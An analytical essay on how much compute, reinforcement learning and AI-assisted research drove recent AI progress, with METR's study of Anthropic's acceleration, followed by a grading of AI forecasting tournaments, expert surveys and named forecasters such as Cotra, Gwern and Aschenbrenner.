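OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the company, estimated that each increase of 0.5 in its version numbers meant about ten times more pre-training compute. Developers paid 75 dollars per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. People liked GPT-4.5's writing, but much cheaper reasoning models beat it at mathematics and coding. Epoch AI found that o1 and even the small o3-mini also beat it on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers that should have suited it. OpenAI ended developers' access to the model that July. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

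Many people took this as proof that scaling up pre-training had stopped working, but figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 contradict that. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly they predict the next token in text they haven't seen, so lower is better. A score of 0.904 means that predicting the next token is on average about as hard as guessing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. The score is this low because OpenAI tests on text from its own code, which is fairly predictable.

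Anthropic's chief science officer answered in December. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure takes no account of RL training. He set OpenAI's figures beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these values:

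| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the other models and scored 10 points above GPT-4o, so the extra pre-training helped. But RL and longer reasoning added 15.5 points in o1 and 22 in o3, with almost no change in the base model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training loss (another name for log-perplexity), while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

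Naam quotes a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five ECI points correspond to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that also holds for Anthropic's version of the ECI, GPT-4.5's gain corresponds to a time horizon four times as long, and o3's to one about twenty times as long. GPT-4.5 seems to have disappointed people mainly because OpenAI had just found a way to get larger gains with far less compute.

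### Pre-training since then

OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pre-training. Pre-training methods may still have improved during that time. OpenAI sold GPT-4o for a fraction of GPT-4's original price, so it may have used efficiency gains to make its models cheaper rather than better.

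*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's newest models have a log-perplexity below 0.8. Pachocki writes that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the company upgraded to a model at about 0.76.

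The curve is based on only thirteen models and a small test set. Ord suspects that its shape is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. One possible problem is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024. It is less likely to explain the drop in 2026, which came well after the change.

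OpenAI has said little about how much of the new progress came from compute. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company credits the progress mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. This groups research with compute, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The largest training runs of early 2025 had already exceeded that. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP in 2022, so most of these Claude models used at most about five times as much. If training compute had grown fivefold each year, it would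 have increased 625 times over those four years.

This is strong evidence that better methods, better data and RL accounted for much of the progress. It doesn't show that Anthropic could have managed with little computing power. "Most" allows for some much larger models. A count of the FLOP in one training run also leaves out failed runs, the experiments that led to the final design, and any compute that other models used to write training material. Epoch AI estimated that even in 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for things other than the final training runs of its released models.

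### METR's study of Anthropic

METR got a much closer look at Anthropic than outsiders usually get. Its staff worked with the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their findings on November 5. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, historical data on efficiency in pre-training and RL, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

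METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for what the index might miss, METR judged that the overall pace of progress had doubled, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

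People have read this as saying that compute no longer matters, which is more than METR found. Training compute could keep growing at its old rate and keep contributing as much as ever. Suppose it supplied half of the earlier progress. At 1.9 times the pace, the same contribution makes up

$$\frac{0.5}{1.9} \approx 26\%$$

of the total. If AI assistance supplied 80% of the additional 0.9, it now accounts for 38% of Anthropic's progress. The remaining 36% comes from everything else, including human ideas. The starting assumption of one half is only for illustration, but with any other share, compute's part of the total would likewise fall by nearly half while its absolute contribution stayed the same.

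The evidence for AI's role is weaker than the evidence against training compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees in informal polls said Anthropic's latest model made them around 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. METR also thought other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

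The index could exaggerate the change because its tasks are easy to check. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Adding these internal models raised it from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier to 1.9. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

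Outsiders can't settle any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgment more than was ideal, and its researchers were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

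### Compute inside the research process

Some critics think METR ruled out the wrong kind of compute. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, points out that Anthropic's AI assistants run on inference compute, which every leading laboratory has increased enormously since METR's baseline period. When Claude writes software, designs experiments or produces training data, the resulting improvement in methods comes partly from compute. Others observed that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its capabilities.

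This seems to be the best objection to the study, and it affects every estimate in this section. Effective compute, $C \times A$, treats methods as separate from compute. If researchers improve $A$ by running more experiments and more AI assistants, some of the credit for $A$ also belongs to computing power. That share is small when a human idea needs only one small test, and much larger when AI agents search through thousands of training recipes.

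The returns to this kind of compute look poor. Naam's figures for OpenAI, a 124-fold rise in tokens per researcher against a 1.6-fold rise in experiments, suggest that most of the extra tokens did not turn into more experiments. Suppose Anthropic's use of tokens grew as much as OpenAI's and caused its whole doubling of pace. The speed of progress would then have risen with token use to the power of

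$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 124} \approx 0.14.$$

That is near the bottom of Naam's ladder, but it still doubles progress per year, which is what matters to a company in a race. Another doubling at this exponent would take another 124-fold increase in tokens, unless the assistants improved, as they have been doing.

Naam also doubts how much research AI assistants can do alone. Internal OpenAI data that Naam discusses show models completing, without human help, 86% of the research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Anthropic published a chart in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completed none of them autonomously. These figures fit METR's finding that AI mostly worked as an assistant, though an assistant can still double the pace of research.

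Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment. It gave no figures for either, so its explanation is a first-hand opinion and can't show what percentage of the gain came from compute. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the October account.

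The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at spending instead of time. According to Noahpinion's summary, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of AI research and concluded that new ideas are probably getting harder to find.

Their result and METR's can both be true. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If a year's progress was worth 1.9 times the previous year's and cost four times as much, the price of each unit of progress roughly doubled. Much of Anthropic's compute serves customers, so the price may have risen less than that. But this is the pattern Ord described, in which progress looks impressive per year but not per unit of resources.

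### What slower growth would do to time horizons

METR's time horizons make it possible to put the disagreement in years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker did this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). From 2019 to 2025, training compute and time horizons both grew at fairly constant exponential rates. In their model, a longer horizon comes from more compute or better algorithms, and better algorithms come from research that itself needs compute. A simplified version is

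$$g_H = k\,(g_C + g_A), \qquad g_A = m\,g_C,$$

where $g_H$, $g_C$ and $g_A$ are the growth rates of the horizon, compute and algorithmic efficiency on a logarithmic scale, and $k$ and $m$ are constants. Substituting the second equation into the first gives $g_H = k(1+m)\,g_C$. The growth of the horizon is then proportional to the growth of compute, so it doesn't matter how one divides the credit between compute and algorithms. If compute stops growing, both stop.

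The table shows what this would mean if horizons doubled every seven months, METR's older estimate, while training compute grew fivefold a year. The last column starts from three-hour tasks, which METR estimates Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of the time, and ends at tasks that take a month of work, about 170 hours.

| Growth in compute per year | Horizon doubles every | Time from three hours to one month |
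|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 7 months | 3.4 years |
| 2.5-fold | 12 months | 6 years |
| 1.4-fold | 33 months | 16 years |

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its own compute, which show growth slowing. In their model, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

The weak point is the assumption that algorithms improve only as fast as compute allows. In the chosen model, AI can't speed up its own development without more chips, but recent data cast some doubt on this. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's update for 2026, calculates that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Growth in training compute hadn't sped up to match. At tenfold a year, going from three hours to a month would take only 21 months.

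According to the post, fast progress came from the rapid early growth of RL and would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable part of computing budgets. METR's study found that Anthropic's progress sped up in that period. Anthropic's index differs from METR's time horizon, but its pace of improvement on a broad set of benchmarks doubled, which would be very unlikely if the company's gains from RL had run out.

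The proportional rule could still hold under a broader definition of compute. If $C$ includes the chips that run experiments and AI assistants, it probably did accelerate at Anthropic, even though training compute didn't. A slowdown in total capacity would then slow research as well as training. METR saw no significant bottleneck in training compute, experiment compute, data or algorithms for the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times as it received more information and said it wasn't confident.

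Benchmark horizons may also be a poor guide to practical work. During the first seven months of 2026, models reached 80% success on OpenAI's internal research tasks only when the tasks took humans up to about 15 minutes. Using Epoch AI's conversion from ECI scores, Naam expected a horizon of about four hours for one of the company's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times as long. The tasks are different, so the gap proves little, but its growth is more informative. In November, Naam reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon on OpenAI's research tasks had grown much more slowly since June than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. If that continues, the studies above will have explained growth in a measure that overstates how fast AI is becoming useful to the people who build it.

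## How forecasting tournaments and surveys fared

Forecasts are a different kind of test from estimates of compute's contribution to past progress, because people commit to a number before they know the answer. Since 2016, thousands of researchers, professional forecasters and interested readers have made predictions about AI, and many of the deadlines have now passed. Most of them underestimated progress on benchmarks and in mathematics, but a few groups did well, and forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate.

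### Benchmark contests in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. The forecasters gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their confidence as well as their best guesses (*AI forecasting one year in*, 2022).

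| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was bold. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecast distributions. This was partly bad luck, because the record MATH score came out on the day of the deadline. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and the group put the chance of a score above 50.3% at only about one in four, even by 2026.

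The 2021 paper that introduced MATH said that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just more scale, as the blog Planned Obsolescence recounts. The paper may have been partly right about what would drive progress, since the model that set the record, Google's Minerva, had extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. But the improvement came within 18 months.

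Some forecasters learned from the surprise. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scored the predictions Steinhardt had registered in July 2022 for June 2023. Accuracy on MATH reached 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and accuracy on MMLU reached 86.4%, somewhat above his median. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU.

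The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Participants worked alone and then in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

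| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So the participants weren't simply pessimistic about technology, and their forecasts of growth could be too high as well as too low.

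Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the rule.

### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace has surveyed AI researchers four times with the research group AI Impacts. In 2016, she asked 352 people who had published at leading conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. The blogger Scott Alexander later graded their median answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Of the milestones he could judge by 2023, the researchers had predicted six too early and six too late. They had correctly predicted that AI would be able to write a high-school history essay in 2023.

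In the summer of 2022 Grace repeated the questions, and the answers were much worse. AI reached nine milestones earlier than the researchers expected and none later. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. They also predicted future dates for some things AI had already done. For example, they expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019.

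Alexander suspects that many people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year is. A hard but possible task would seem about six years away in both 2016 and 2022. The data are halfway consistent with this, since the typical predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, rather than six. People who answer this way will look accurate if progress happens to match their usual estimate, but they will look foolish if it speeds up.

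Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2016 the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but when Grace asked about automating every occupation, it was 2138. The first date has since moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 2024 survey drew 1,580 usable responses, but only about 10% of the people invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its sample from.

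The largest miss was in mathematics. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 (Benjamin Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years ahead of the forecast, with a proof verified in Lean.

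The forecast had moved in the wrong direction, to 2054 from about 2050. The median a year earlier had been 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The 2054 date is also hard to reconcile with the same survey's date of 2042 for machines that do everything better than people, since "everything" presumably includes mathematics. These look like quick guesses and shouldn't be treated as a considered expert view of what scaling can do.

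### Forecasts for 2025 that were about right

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. The 421 people who answered were mostly early in their careers and expected very fast progress. Half thought machines would do every task better than people by 2030. Epoch AI analyzed how accurate their predictions were.

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
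|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

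This group predicted benchmark results well. Its forecasts were nearly exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for Cybench and OSWorld, and too high for SWE-Bench Verified.

The survey's almost perfect median forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of about 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the final result and those made afterwards were somewhat above it, so the overall median fell close to the result. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI's own tests, which decided the outcome, gave o3 at most about 19%.

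Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Their calibration was good on the benchmarks, where between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the answer, but much worse on revenue, where 58% did. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, since the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But even threefold growth from there would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

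Other readers have been far more overconfident. In late 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer (*AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini 2025). On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that any possible answer would have fallen within at most half of them. Carlini saw the same overconfidence in people who expected AI to take everyone's job and in people who thought it was a fad.

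### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025 to survey the same people repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts (including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Many of LEAP's questions concern 2030 or later, but Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared forecasts on some of the early questions with outcomes in October 2026.

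| Question | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Well below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

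Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, by a small amount.

Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, but two of the five he scored, 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, were still much too low. His forecasts of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 and of AI helping with 12% of work tasks by 2027 both looked on track in October. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

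AI Digest's readers forecast FrontierMath scores more accurately than Todd, even though they answered months earlier. They expected 40% by the end of 2025, while he expected 32% by the end of 2026. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the readers started from OpenAI's higher figure for o3, but a group that expected very fast progress still came closer than a panel chosen for expertise.

The panel forecast progress on famous mathematics problems better than the surveyed researchers did, but it was still too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

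### Two mistakes about trends

Todd traced his low forecasts to two mistakes. One was expecting AI progress to fall back toward its older, slower trend. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number about halfway between the two trends, but the faster trend continued.

METR's time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. A forecast that hedges by taking the midpoint of these rates on a logarithmic scale assumes growth of about 5.5-fold a year. After 18 months, the horizon would be 13 times as long at that rate but 32 times as long at the faster one, so the hedged forecast would be too low by a factor of 2.5 if the faster growth continued. Hedging was still reasonable with so little data. The XPT participants who expected carbon capture to grow quickly made the opposite mistake.

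Todd's other mistake was to read scores on a linear scale. Todd came to think that a step that takes a model from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is a doubling, so an equal step should take a model at 10% to about 20%, rather than the 12% that a linear reading predicts.

The S-shaped curve that Ord's rule for inference compute implies gives the same result. If compute grows exponentially, the odds of a right answer do too:

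$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,k^t,$$

where $p_0$ is the score today, $p_t$ is the score after $t$ years and $k$ is the yearly growth in the odds. When $p$ is small, the odds are almost equal to the score, so the score itself multiplies. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds. Another doubling takes 10% to 18%, 50% to 67%, and 90% to only 95%.

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Extending a straight line through those two points gives about 70% by September 2026, while assuming a constant percentage growth rate in the odds of a correct answer gives about 90%. The actual score was 94%.

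The odds scale's apparent success depends heavily on the starting point. If the forecast starts from the 24% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, the same formula predicts only about 55%. The right scale helps little if the trend is wrong. By his own account, Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

### Benchmarks and the economy

Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while." This was easier to predict than a benchmark score, since GDP growth and employment usually change slowly. In the XPT, a rule that predicted no change also beat individual forecasters.

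An earlier tournament showed a similar gap. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that could be chance. Across all the questions, they showed no bias toward fast or slow progress. The result for computing power is weak evidence about AI, because some of those questions concerned a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

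Revenue suggests that AI is becoming more useful as it gets better at tests. Even AI Digest's optimistic readers expected only about half the revenue that AI companies were earning by the end of 2025. But $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output, so AI companies can grow far faster than expected without a visible effect on GDP.

Economists and AI experts still disagree about how long this will last. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about economic growth up to 2030, so nobody can score the forecasts for several years. In the scenario of moderate AI progress, all four groups expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth (Klement on Investing, *How fast is AI going to develop?*). Even with rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year. *Expert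 survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the fastest scenarios also included a fall in the share of people working or looking for work.

### Did believers in scaling forecast better?

These exercises are weak evidence about scaling because most grouped people by profession or forecasting record, not by how much they thought compute mattered. Some XPT teams did discuss scaling. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) lists "scaling laws may hold" among their arguments for early advanced AI, and the possibility that those laws fail among the arguments for a later date. But these are summaries of team discussions, so they don't show whether people who accepted the scaling argument made better forecasts.

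AI Digest's survey comes closest to a test. Epoch AI compared participants who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Expecting human-level AI soon also isn't the same as believing in scaling, because someone can expect compute to raise benchmark scores quickly and still think the scores have little to do with human-level AI.

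A forecaster who understood the returns to compute perfectly could still have expected far too little progress by underestimating how much compute would be used. Both groups in the XPT expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. Grok 4's training in 2025 took about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second, so at 20% of that speed the run would take about 700 million chip-hours. Even at a dollar per chip-hour, this 2025 run would cost nearly four times the top of the range forecast for 2030.

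A forecaster who gets the score right may still be wrong about the cause, since the trend reflects both compute and better methods. Checking this requires knowing the forecaster's reasons in advance, and Steinhardt is one of the few who published them. For 2023, he predicted that MMLU scores would rise mainly because developers scaled up general language models. They did, and GPT-4 set the record without special training for the test. His MATH forecast was also close, but he credited a larger and better-trained model with only about 6 of the 18 points gained. He thought more came from training the model to write out solutions step by step.

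## The records of named forecasters

Steinhardt answered questions with fixed deadlines and published his reasons in advance. The forecasters cited most often in arguments about scaling usually chose their own questions, and many gave no probabilities, so grading their forecasts takes more judgment. Several were right about computing power but wrong about what would follow from it.

### Dates drawn from hardware trends

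The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of various brains and extrapolated the falling price of computation to predict when machines would match them. As Gwern recounts in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Moravec predicted that hardware would become cheap enough for insect-level systems in the 2010s and for the first systems somewhat below human level in the 2020s.

Both decades fit what happened. But Moravec also estimated that the human brain performs roughly $10^{14}$ operations per second, and the fastest supercomputers reached that speed in 2005, when nobody had a program that could use it to think. His method predicted well when hardware would become affordable, and workable AI techniques happened to arrive at about the same time.

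The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended similar curves in a 1999 book and predicted human-level AI by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a strict version of the Turing test by then. The bet is still open, and Kurzweil's date looks far more reasonable now than it did at the time. Some of his other predictions have little to do with chips. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly collection of dated claims, quotes him expecting molecule-sized robots to enter people's brains through the capillaries in the 2030s.

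Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long given a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) by 2028. In November 2026 he raised that to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

### Cotra's compute model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, turned this kind of reasoning into a detailed model, usually called Bio Anchors. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, she wanted to predict when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made several guesses at how much compute it would take to train such a system, mostly from comparisons with biology. The highest, about $10^{45}$ FLOP, was based on every calculation in every animal brain in evolutionary history. She averaged the guesses, giving more weight to the plausible ones, and worked out when effective compute would reach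 that level, with the answer centered on the 2050s.

Scott Alexander graded Cotra's model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of its assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had come close on company spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the data center boom. Her big mistake was to expect algorithmic progress to make compute about 1.3 times as effective each year, when the actual figure was about 3.

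A simplified version of the model shows how much this mattered. If effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, covering twelve orders of magnitude (roughly the distance Alexander gives) takes

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} g} \text{ years}.$$

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
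| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra's own calculation was more complicated, so these aren't her dates. Still, correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes most of the error. Her forecast was one of the most careful based on compute, and its dates were far too late mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

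Cotra had said that she had researched this part least. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She chose a lower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a vague goal. Alexander thinks progress was instead slower on image recognition, because it was an easy task whose best improvements people had already found.

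Critics had found some of the weak points in Cotra's model. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model rested on one or two assumptions, and gave algorithmic progress as a secondary example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said the model was overconfident because it used single values where it should have used ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander doesn't think one has appeared, and he considers the 2024 arrival of reasoning models only a kink in the trend.

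One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested, less flatteringly, that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's answer in advance. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date seemed respectable. Alexander replied that she had almost no other data to choose from. Nobody can rule out the suspicion, and it applies equally to forecasters who now get dates around 2030. Crox's corrected version of Tom Davidson's later model gives 2030. Alexander notes that this matches the current mood, but the forecast can't be tested yet.

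### Gwern and Aschenbrenner on bigger models

In 2020 Gwern predicted that neural networks would keep getting more capable as developers made them larger and trained them on more data. That was a minority view, and he was right. He got some details wrong. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race, and he expected developers to move toward models with trillions of parameters.

Two years later, Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, predicted instead that parameter counts would stop rising for models that use all their parameters on every token. He also expected large gains from better ways of sampling from models and from "inner-monologue" techniques, an early name for chains of thought. He listed mathematics among possible surprises, since he thought automated proof might be close to a breakthrough. These predictions all look good now. His hopes for networks without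 attention, a central part of the transformer, have not been met, and no one has yet shown that scale alone makes image models resistant to deliberately altered pictures.

Gwern was right that scaling would work, but he didn't foresee ChatGPT, which led to much of the spending on it. He had thought the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and he later marked this prediction as his most important mistake. ChatGPT's release made those companies panic and set off the rush for chips that made compute grow so fast. Gwern doesn't blame himself, since nobody at OpenAI expected this either.

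Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible." He expected physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, very close to the 10.7-fold in Alexander's comparison. He also expected gains from removing obstacles that kept models from using their abilities, such as having too little time to think. OpenAI announced o1 three months after the essay. His main prediction isn't due until the end of 2027.

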